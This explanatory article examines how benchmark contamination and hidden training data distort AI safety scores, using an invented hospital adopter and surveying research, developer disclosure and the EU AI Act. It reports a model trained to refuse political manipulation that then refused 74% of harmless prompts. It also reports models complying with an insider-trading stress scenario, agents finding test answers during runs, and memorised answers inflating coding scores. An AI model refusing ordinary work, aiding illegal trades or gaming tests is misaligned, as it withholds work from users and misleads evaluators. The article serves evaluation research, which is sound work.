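# Judging an AI model's safety without seeing its training data, and how benchmark contamination misleads

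## What a safety score can show when the training data is hidden

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or scenarios, with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to measure how often an AI model behaves harmfully. For a chat model, the set is often a list of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. Many organisations adopt a model that another organisation, the developer, has trained. These adopters can read the safety scores but usually not the training data, which limits what they can learn from the scores. A model may refuse a test prompt because it refuses requests of that kind. It may also refuse because its training data included that exact prompt paired with a refusal, in which case the refusal is weak evidence of how it will respond to other harmful requests. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students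 who cannot be told apart by their exam marks because both score 92%, one by working through the questions and the other by using the answer key.

In this invented example, a hospital is choosing between two models for a staff assistant. Each model refuses 380 of the 400 harmful requests in the same public benchmark, or 95%. The hospital sees the scores, the requests, and whatever the developers wrote about their models, and it can send both models its own prompts. If one is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the hospital can also run it on its own machines, but the download usually leaves out the training data. The hospital does not see which texts the developers collected, which examples of refusal they wrote or bought, or whether the training data includes any of the 400 requests.

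The test questions could be in the data for either of two training stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text over a very large collection, much of it copied from the web. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant and teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes post-training for a family of models whose makers published the data. They fine-tuned the model on prompts paired with good answers, then trained it on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and then rewarded it on tasks where a program can check the result. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in the first step concerned safety or other requests that the model should decline. When the makers repeated that step without the safety data, the smaller model's average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most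 other skills stayed about the same. For most models, the adopter never sees this safety data.

Even if the training data were visible, a safety score of 95% would be a fairly narrow finding. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their makers already knew about, and 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate. A refusal rate is also only an indirect measure of harm. A model that refuses twice as often does not necessarily cause half the damage, and the rate on a list of prompts is not the probability of harm in use. Fixed lists of known harms are also easy to train on, which is a further problem when the training data is hidden.

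### The rule of separate training and test sets

Machine learning researchers have long guarded against mistaking memory for skill by splitting their data, training a model on one part and testing it on the other. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls this perhaps the most important rule in the field, one that students learn in their first year. Merely memorising the training examples doesn't help a model on the test set, so the test score estimates how well the model will do on new cases of the same sort.

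In their own experiments, research teams have both the training set and the test set, so they can make sure that the two don't overlap. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, trained models to refuse 80 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and then tested them on 296 different ones.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a change that commercial models brought about. The designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training set and the test set. Now developers choose their own training data, which they often don't disclose, and outsiders write the tests, which they often publish. The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that statistical theory calls for locking test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet. This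 was tolerable while models trained on fixed collections. Once developers began training on the web at large, their training data could include the published tests, and outsiders could not check which ones a given developer had picked up.

Zhang and colleagues use the term train-test overlap for the extent to which a test's items appear in a model's training data. They give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reported strong results on problems from the programming site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outside check then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. That drop is hard to explain unless the model had memorized some of the old problems, although ten problems is a small sample and the later ones may have been harder. Developers could settle such questions by publishing overlap figures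 or the training data itself, but they had done so for only 9 of the 30 models that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024.

Overlap and contamination are not quite the same. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of contamination, and some of the work they survey does not count overlap that leaves the score unchanged. The most useful definition for an adopter is close to Angulo and colleagues' definition, because it starts from what the score is supposed to measure. Contamination is information about a test reaching the model, in training or during the test, by a route that makes the score misstate the property measured. The information can be the test item, its source material, an outcome that has since become known, the general pattern of the items, or an answer the model finds during the test. On this definition,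 a model can have seen a test prompt without contamination if its refusal still reflects how it treats such requests in general. For a closed model, Angulo and colleagues think the truthful entry for exposure to the test items is often "unknown".

### What one score leaves open

How much difference could the unknown make? Let c be the share of benchmark prompts that the model saw in training. Then

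observed refusal rate = c × (rate on seen prompts) + (1 − c) × (rate on unseen prompts)

The hospital knows the left-hand side of the equation, 95%, but none of the values on the right. As a bad case, suppose the model always refuses a prompt it has seen. Then all 20 of the requests it answered were unseen, and the fewer unseen prompts there are, the higher the model's failure rate on them.

| Share of prompts seen (c) | Unseen prompts, of 400 | Unseen prompts refused | Refusal rate on unseen prompts | Harmful-response rate on unseen prompts |
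|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 380 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 160 | 140 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The hospital's two models have identical scores, but one could be in the top row and the other in the bottom row, a tenfold difference in this rate on unseen prompts. The bottom row's 50% is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 prompts, which gives a plausible range of about 35% to 65%.

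These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the model refuses every seen prompt. If it refuses 97% of them instead, a c of 0.6 gives a refusal rate of 92% on unseen prompts, not 87.5%. If it refuses seen and unseen prompts equally often, c makes no difference. So even an adopter who learned the overlap would still not know the refusal rate on unseen prompts, and the table gives only a range of possibilities, with no estimate of which is likely.

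Dropping the prompts a model saw in training doesn't always give its true score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats a test score as part true performance and part contamination. It uses pairs of models trained identically, except that one of each pair also trained on test items, and tests whether the clean model's score can be recovered from the other's. Dropping the seen items was enough when they were a random selection, but not when they were harder or easier than the rest. In the hospital's case, suppose the 240 seen prompts in the middle row were crude requests that the model would have refused anyway. Then exposure changed nothing, 95% is the true score for the whole list, and the 160 unseen prompts were harder. If the 240 were the difficult prompts, the true score for the whole list is lower than 87.5%. The paper's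 experiments used tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the arithmetic is the same for refusals. An adopter can't use the paper's remedy, in which the developer deliberately puts some test items into training at known rates and measures the effect.

A low score is easier to use than a high one, which may be inflated by prompts the model saw in training. If seeing a prompt makes the model no less likely to refuse it, the model would have scored no higher on the whole list had it seen none of the prompts. A hospital that requires 95% on such a list can therefore reject a model that scores 80% without knowing anything about its training data. The assumption seems reasonable for prompts that developers use in refusal training, but it can fail, for instance when a prompt circulates on the web together with a compliant answer.

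### Safety training and training to the test

Most of the thinking about contamination comes from tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where the model ideally has not seen the problem before. Having seen many similar problems can also spoil the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason through the next question of that style, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

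Safety is different because developers are supposed to train models on harmful requests. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent because the request resembles thousands of others from its post-training, it has done what the hospital wanted. The important question is whether the model also refuses harmful requests that were not in its training set, phrased the way real users phrase them.

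Safety training uses harmful requests to change how a model treats harmful requests in general, whereas training to the test uses the benchmark's own prompts, or material so close to them that the score rises while behaviour elsewhere hardly changes. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) draws a similar line in its experiments. It does not count fine-tuning on a dataset's training split, or further training on other data from the same domain, as contamination, but it does count fine-tuning on the test split, which it labels "cheating".

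Safety training data and test data are hard to separate fully, because the same families of datasets supply both. WildGuardMix, a large public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, includes a test set of 1,725 prompt-response pairs called WildGuardTest. The Tulu 3 team trained on 50,000 prompts from the collection and reported refusal rates on WildGuardTest. They first removed the training items that overlapped with their safety tests, which came to 1.1% of WildGuardMix and, more surprisingly, 5.4% of a set of ordinary user conversations included for general chat. That makes the test clean in the usual sense, but a test that shares its harm categories and labelling scheme with the training data still mostly measures how the model handles prompts like those it was trained on. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) therefore classes WildGuardTest as "in-distribution" for a method tuned on WildGuardMix.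 *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) goes further. It presents a guard model, a separate classifier that flags harmful requests or answers around a main model, and states that because this model was trained on WildGuardMix, the held-out part of the collection is not an independent external check.

Legitimate preparation can also distort a comparison between models, which is what the hospital needs to make. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 models on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on the knowledge test and 19 on the mathematics test. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related practice material, and the gap nearly vanished. The newer models had apparently had more practice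 at that kind of test. The researchers do not regard such practice as malpractice, and their evidence concerns capability, not refusals, in models that are now old. But the same thing could plausibly happen with safety scores if one developer built its refusal training around the public benchmarks and the other did not. Fine-tuning both models on the same material would not help the hospital much, because it requires access to their weights, and fine-tuning them on refusals would change the behaviour the hospital is trying to measure.

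The evidence is mixed on whether refusal carries over to new prompts. One guard model did 57.2 points worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public datasets, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). But in *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse only requests for political manipulation, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Taken alone, this result is very strong evidence of carry-over, because the training did not cover the topics of those benchmarks.

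But the same model went from refusing 2% to refusing 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. It had learned to refuse very widely, which looks the same as good judgement on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests. Hospital staff have ordinary reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons, so such a model would be close to useless to them despite its nearly perfect safety score. López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless, to the training data. On pairs kept out of training, refusals of the harmless prompts dropped from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the harmful ones from 91.88% to 87.72%. A ranking based only on refusals of harmful requests would place the more usable of those two models second.

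## How test material reaches a model, and how far it moves the score

A benchmark's contents can reach a model without any developer choosing to train on them. People copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forum threads and other datasets, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and developers then collect those copies with the rest of the web. Even a benchmark behind a login can reach a model indirectly, for example when a developer trains it on the outputs of another model that had already learned the items.

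Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, based on whether the information reached the model in training or during the test and, if in training, what it was about. They order the types so that the main remedy for each one does not eliminate the next.

| Type | What reaches the model | What closes it | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording or language | Keeping the items private, or removing them from the training data | (none listed) |
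| Derivative | The document behind the item | Control over where the source material comes from; items that combine several sources | Keeping the items private |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known after the item's sources appeared | Questions that are still open at the model's training cutoff | Control over the sources, which are older than the outcome |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | Changing surface details or generating new items, and comparing the scores | Writing new items after the cutoff |
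| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test run | Clearing answers from the test environment, isolating it, and reading the transcripts | Every remedy that works on the training data |

### The five types in practice

Direct contamination, the familiar kind, includes paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies. To settle doubtful cases, Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. In a safety example, *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained models to refuse in a psychologically informed way and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts that also come in reworded versions. Thirty-seven of the 440 prompts (8.4%) were already in the training data, because both collections draw on public safety datasets. *PsychoSafe* dropped those prompts and their rewordings and scored the models on the remaining 403. Without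 that check, an adopter reading the score could not have known that the models had already seen some of the prompts.

In derivative contamination, a model has been trained on the documents that the test writers worked from, even if not on the test itself. This is hard to avoid in fields such as law, medicine and computer security, where test writers need a documented right answer and usually take it from a public source. One example is EVMbench, which OpenAI and Paradigm released in February 2026. It tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such programs, objected that the benchmark's 120 flaws come mainly from public audit contests in 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin puts the training cutoffs of the best-performing models between May and August 2025, so those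 models had probably been trained on many of the audit reports. EVMbench contains a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter a test file out of future training data, but this does not address audit reports that models have already been trained on.

OpenZeppelin did not measure how much the reports helped the models. It also sells security services and is developing AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such benchmarks. Its argument from dates is still sound, though it shows only that exposure was likely. The company's researchers also found at least four "high-severity" flaws that they believe don't work as described in the audits from after August 2025, where memory should matter least. So restricting the test to recent items would reduce the contamination but still leave some wrong answers in the answer key.

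Temporal contamination occurs when a model has to predict something that had already happened by the time its developer trained it. In an example from Angulo and colleagues, a model has to work out from older evidence which gene causes a disease, but its training data includes the discovery. The question may be newly written and its sources may all be old, so a search for copied text finds nothing. Refusal tests rarely take this form, and documented examples from safety testing are hard to find. A security test would have this problem if a model had to predict which of last year's software flaws attackers would exploit, and its training data covered the attacks.

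Distributional contamination is the hardest type to apply to safety. The test items are new and private, but the model has practised so many items of the same pattern that it can answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. Some models do well on newly written word problems, then fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Refusal training, however, is supposed to consist of many examples of harmful requests. In *HARC* (2026), a study of refusal training, one training set shared topics with the test attacks but not exact prompts. This overlap is ordinary preparation if the model also refuses harmful requests on other topics and in other phrasings, but contamination if it has learned only the pattern. Checking for matching prompts can't distinguish the two. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold, but ask evaluators to choose in advance a set of changes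 that should not matter and to report the score with and without them. A gap larger than chance is evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof.

A model that can browse the web or open files may come across the answers while it is taking the test. This acquired contamination happens during a particular run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out for everyone who later uses the benchmark. EVMbench switches off web access, which stops models from finding answers online during the test but does not change what they read in training. Telling the model not to look for the answers is not a control, because the result would then depend on whether the model obeys. A chat model that the hospital tests without tools cannot pick up answers this way.

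### What a held-out test closes

The taxonomy's central claim is that a private, held-out test prevents only direct contamination. A hospital could keep its clinical questions private, but a model may already know the cases if the questions are based on published case reports, or the template if new questions follow an old one. An AI agent with access to the folder containing the answers could read them even though the test was private.

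The claim is partly true by definition, since Angulo and colleagues define direct contamination as the exposure that privacy would have prevented. It is also less discouraging than it sounds, because one careful test can address several types of contamination at once. If the hospital writes prompts from its own unpublished staff questions and sends them to a chat model without tools, it has dealt with direct, derivative and acquired contamination, and temporal contamination hardly arises. It can check for the remaining type, distributional contamination, by rewording the prompts. The claim is most useful as a warning that the label "held-out" describes only who has seen the items, when an adopter also needs to know where they came from.

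The taxonomy is new and has not yet been tried on a broad set of known cases. The paper concedes that distributional contamination is hard to separate from bad test design. When two outsiders applied the taxonomy to published evaluations for the paper, they often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was even possible in a given test.

### How much exposure adds to a score

An adopter who knows how test material reached a model still doesn't know how much it changed the score. The experiments that measure this effect use tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. None of those described here measured refusals, so an adopter can't use their figures to correct a safety score. The figures do show how much exposure can change a score when the researcher knows exactly what the model saw.

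Items a model has seen may be easier than those it hasn't, so Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, controlled which items each model saw. Each task asks the model to choose one of four values to complete a short database query or Python program. The right value is an arbitrary entry in a private register and can't be inferred from the task, so a model that has not seen the entry can only guess and will score about 25%. Singh built 2,048 such tasks. For each model and kind of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior), one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the other half. Every task therefore has one score with exposure and one without, at the same difficulty.

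| Model and kind of task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain (points) | Gain when reworded | Gain when names in the task change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

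All of these gains are too large to be explained by chance variation between tasks. This is good evidence that exposure by itself raises scores, which comparisons of existing models can rarely establish. The sizes of the gains are less informative, because the training data contained each answer 32 times in each of two formats, and the models still got most of the tasks wrong. Singh also set the strength of the adapters separately for each combination of model and task, and that setting probably affects the gain. Singh does not offer the figures as an estimate of the effect of ordinary exposure on the web.

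The last two columns seem to show that rewording a public benchmark does little to remove the advantage. That is probably true of many benchmarks, but the design of this experiment favours that result. Unlike a reworded safety prompt, each task carries a unique key that stays the same in every version, so a model can use the key to identify the task however it is worded.

Singh's tasks also differ from safety tests in that each has its own arbitrary answer, so learning one answer doesn't help with the next. In a refusal benchmark, the right response is nearly always to refuse, so exposure to some of the prompts could well raise refusals on the others.

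Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied that kind of spread, again with capability tests. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training texts that say the same as a test item in different words. Their working definition also includes any text that would teach a model enough to solve the item. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open-weight model whose training data is public. A program picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates.

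Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of a set of Codeforces problems, and the true share is probably higher because the search covered only the closest matches. Standard text-matching filters caught few of these duplicates. The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because some duplicates are hard to avoid. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of Python code will include one. A model that has read such code has partly just learned to program, so the term "contamination" doesn't fit every duplicate.

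More importantly, training on duplicates of some benchmark items can also raise the score on held-out items. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, so comparing them would not have revealed the contamination. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy about as much as exact copies. Accuracy on a different test with detective stories stayed at about 28%, which is only weak evidence that the model got better at MuSR and not at reasoning in general, because it was close to guessing on the detective stories from the start. The training examples also included worked solutions from a stronger model, so part of the gain may come from practice in setting out an answer.

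Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy, and duplicates produced one way lowered it by more than 8 points. That test was already compromised, because at least 49.5% of its items were in Olmo 3's training data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out half by 7.2 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval, another coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like improved programming ability than contamination.

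Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of a realistic amount of contamination. From the MBPP search, they inferred that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on ordinary data with MuSR duplicates mixed in at that rate. These models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on held-out MuSR items than copies trained on clean data.

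This is the most relevant figure in the study, but it is less reliable than it looks. The contamination level was taken from MBPP, where duplicates are very common, while the study found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The models also went through the data ten times. For Olmo 3, there was no gap on held-out items after five passes, and some of the later gap arose because the clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The study is fairly strong evidence that training on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest, but weaker evidence that this adds ten points to the scores of real models.

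Some spread of refusals to new prompts is welcome, as in the Qwen model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained only on political requests. It would be worrying if a model's refusals spread to other prompts in the benchmark's style but not to prompts written the way hospital staff write. The experiments on semantic duplicates suggest this could happen, but they don't test it.

### When early exposure fades

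The effect of exposure can also wear off. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch and inserted exact benchmark questions into the pretraining data between 4 and 144 times each. They held out 10,000 other questions and measured the effect of exposure as the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

That effect depended heavily on how much other text the model was trained on. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for each of a model's parameters. With that amount of text, four repetitions raised accuracy from 49% to 65% in a model with 774 million parameters, and 144 repetitions raised it to 96%. But many recent models are trained on much more. Llama 3 70B, for example, was reportedly trained on over ten times the amount the rule recommends.

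To imitate a long run, Bordt and colleagues showed a 124-million-parameter model the benchmark questions only near the start of training, then continued with clean text. After five more Chinchilla lengths, the model had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. They also showed benchmark questions four times to a partly trained OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and this raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After only 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about 2 points.

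In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for seven times the Chinchilla length. Four repetitions of the test material left a gain of about one point, while 144 left a gain of 19 points. They spread the repetitions evenly over training, so some came late. The earlier study had also found that models remember best what they see repeatedly throughout training.

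These results are compatible with those of Singh and of Spiesberger and colleagues because the conditions differed. The forgetting studies put exact copies into pretraining and followed them with a great deal of other text. The other two studies repeated the test material many times in a short fine-tuning stage, then tested the model immediately. A semantic duplicate may also be harder to forget than an exact copy, since similar texts tend to recur throughout training, but neither forgetting study tested this.

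Model size is a further uncertainty. Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens. Repeating test material four times gave the smallest model an advantage of 5 points and the largest, with 1.6 billion parameters, an advantage of 20. Models in commercial use are often far larger. Bordt and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 405B has forgotten the data from the beginning of its training, but they infer this from its training settings and did not test it.

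For the hospital, the timing of the exposure matters a lot. If the 400 requests were on a web page that the developer collected once, early in pretraining, they probably had little effect on the score. If they were among the refusal examples in post-training, the hospital can rely much less on the model having forgotten them, because post-training comes last and is comparatively short. Safety prompts are also most likely to appear in post-training, as the overlap in PsychoSafe suggests. How long a model remembers a refusal learned from one particular prompt is still unknown.

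### A coding benchmark with errors in both directions

The best-documented case in a widely used benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, again a capability test. It consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a fault that the project's programmers have already fixed. A model receives the description of the fault and the old code, and passes if its repair satisfies a set of tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of the audit behind that decision.

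In the audit, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have remembered. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original repair or specific details of the task description word for word. GPT-5 could see the correct repair while it asked and might have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest examples for this.

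GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, both of which are in the public release notes. In the taxonomy of Angulo and colleagues, this would be derivative contamination, because the notes are not part of the benchmark. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Small differences near the top of this benchmark therefore mean very little, although this does not show that memory explains the rise, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how many points exposure added overall.

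The audit also found errors that lower scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and at least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a function name that was not in the description. Such faults increase the effect of contamination on scores, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply the name, while a more capable model that has never seen the repair fails the test.

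OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model evaluations, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Safety benchmarks can have similar faults. For example, if a harmless prompt is labelled "harmful", a model loses a point for correctly answering it.

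### A published scenario that some newer models fail

In most of the experiments above, exposure raised scores or made little difference, though one kind of semantic duplicate lowered them on ZebraLogic. A small study posted on a web forum suggests that exposure might also lower a safety score. It used an insider-trading scenario, published in 2024, in which a model is pressured to make an illegal trade and should refuse. The study created 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each one 100 times on models from several families and generations.

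Claude Sonnet 4 refused every variant. Llama 3.3 went along with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs on the published wording, but in about 1% of runs on the shorter variants. Qwen 3 did so in none of its runs on the much shorter variants and in about 30% on those just below the original length. The authors interpret this as a sign that the published prompt had entered the training data and created a blind spot around its wording.

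That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The study covers one scenario and a handful of models, and nobody outside the developers knows whether the scenario was in the models' training data. Its creators had put a canary string in their dataset so that developers could filter it out. Length could explain much of the pattern, since variants about as long as the original also did worse, and the shorter ones may have lost some of the pressure that makes the scenario difficult. The study describes the cause as an open question.

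If they are right, a low score on a famous public scenario could make a model look worse than it is. The hospital's rule of rejecting any model that scores 80% assumes that having seen a prompt never makes a model less likely to refuse it, and that would be false here. A few such prompts would not lower a score on 400 prompts much, but they could decide the result of a test built around one or two well-known scenarios. The hospital still should not dismiss the failure, because a model that helps with insider trading in 85% of runs on one wording has a real defect, whatever caused it, and staff or outsiders could use a similar wording by chance.

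## What to ask the developer, and what developers disclose

Usually only the developer can find out whether a test prompt was in a model's training data, so an adopter should read what the developer has published and then ask for what is missing.

Many developers publish a system card when they release a model. It describes the safety tests and their results, and can show which version the developer tested and sometimes how. A training-data summary describes the data by type and source, such as web pages, licensed books or conversations with users, but seldom in enough detail to name any benchmarks. An evaluation report, written by whoever ran a test, can show what the evaluators did, though outside evaluators usually can't see the training data either. Contract documentation, which the developer gives a customer privately, may be the most useful of these because a buyer can make a specific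 answer a condition of the purchase.

*A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, already brings together some of this information in reports on one model from each of 13 companies. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the Stanford team prepared the other six. The reports cover models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, so the hospital can't assume the answers hold for a newer model from the same company.

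### How much developers disclose

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the main models of 30 developers and found adequate information about overlap between training and test data for 9 of them. The survey covers results released before September 2024, so it is dated, but it is still the most direct evidence on this question. They searched papers, technical reports and company websites. A developer passed if it had published its training data, or if it had given overlap figures and clearly described its method. They did not judge whether the method was sound. Four developers passed by publishing their data, and five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) by publishing overlap figures or describing how they had filtered their data.

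Three of those five (Writer, Alibaba and Apple) passed only because Zhang and colleagues contacted every developer that had failed at first and asked for what was missing. About one in eight of those contacted supplied it. That rate is low, but asking takes little effort, and a paying customer may have more leverage than a university.

The answers were also incomplete. Writer found some overlap with 13 of the 27 test sets it checked. Alibaba gave figures for 8 of the 14 tests on which it had reported results. None of the tests listed for Meta, Alibaba or Apple measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so even these relatively open developers told adopters nothing about overlap with refusal tests.

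*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader and more recent survey, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes a higher bar for several indicators and a changed list of companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

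None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap. That includes IBM, which scored 95 overall, and OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which had passed the 2024 survey with earlier models. The two studies may have set different thresholds, so this is only suggestive evidence of backsliding. The indicator also covers only capability tests, so a company could earn the point without checking any safety tests for overlap.

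The Index gives only weak evidence that developers are more open if they let anyone download their models. Among those that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A better predictor was whether a company sells mainly to other businesses. The four companies that do earned around five times as many points as the rest on questions about data, computing power and other inputs. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions, but four companies are too few to establish that.

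Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 38 documents: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party evaluation reports. For the first capability score in each document's main text, the coders recorded whether the document fully reported, only mentioned or omitted a control for each of the five types of contamination.

| Type of contamination | Fully reported, all documents | At least mentioned, all documents | At least mentioned, system cards |
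|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 0% |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 17% |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 44% |

The last row counts only the 21 documents, 9 of them system cards, in which the model could have reached information outside its own weights. No document addressed all five types of contamination, and no system card fully reported a control for any of them. The percentages represent very small counts, such as two benchmark papers for the 5% on direct contamination and one third-party report for the 5% on acquired contamination.

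The two coders often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight things they coded, with a median of 0.21. Some of these scores are low partly because kappa drops sharply when nearly every answer is "absent". On derivative contamination, kappa was 0.00 even though the coders gave the same answer for 79% of the documents. On acquired contamination the disagreement was real, and more than half of the remaining disputes were about whether the category applied at all. One of the paper's authors settled the disputes, and depending on those decisions, the share of full reports for acquired contamination could have been anywhere from 0% to 45%.

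The sample is also narrow. Seven organisations account for 19 of the 38 documents, and four of those seven wrote all the system cards. A system card may describe dozens of tests, but the coders assessed only the first capability score, even when a later one was better documented. So the audit can't show that system cards never discuss contamination, and it did not examine safety scores. But no system card even mentioned a control for direct contamination, so the hospital will probably have to ask.

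### What the law requires

The law gives some adopters a right to information, though not to the figure they most need here. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out the main duties in Article 53. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give a shorter set of documents to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

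Annex XII sets the minimum contents of the documents for system builders. Most of the items are practical, such as the model's size, licence and input formats. One item covers the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it. Under this item, the hospital could reasonably ask whether the curation included removing benchmark prompts. But the Annex does not require overlap figures for any test, and Article 53 protects trade secrets, so the developer could probably answer in general terms.

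The hospital's right to these documents depends on what it buys. If it connects to a model over an interface and builds its own staff assistant, it probably counts as the provider of that system, which would give it the right to the documents under Article 53. If it buys a finished assistant from a software company, that company has the right instead, and the hospital gets only the public summary and whatever it can secure by contract. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems provide for instructions to the organisations that use them, but many staff assistants will not count as high-risk.

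Under the Act, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use, does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or system builders. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. This exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A hospital that downloads a small open-source model may therefore be entitled to less documentation than one that pays for a closed model, though it can examine the model itself much more freely.

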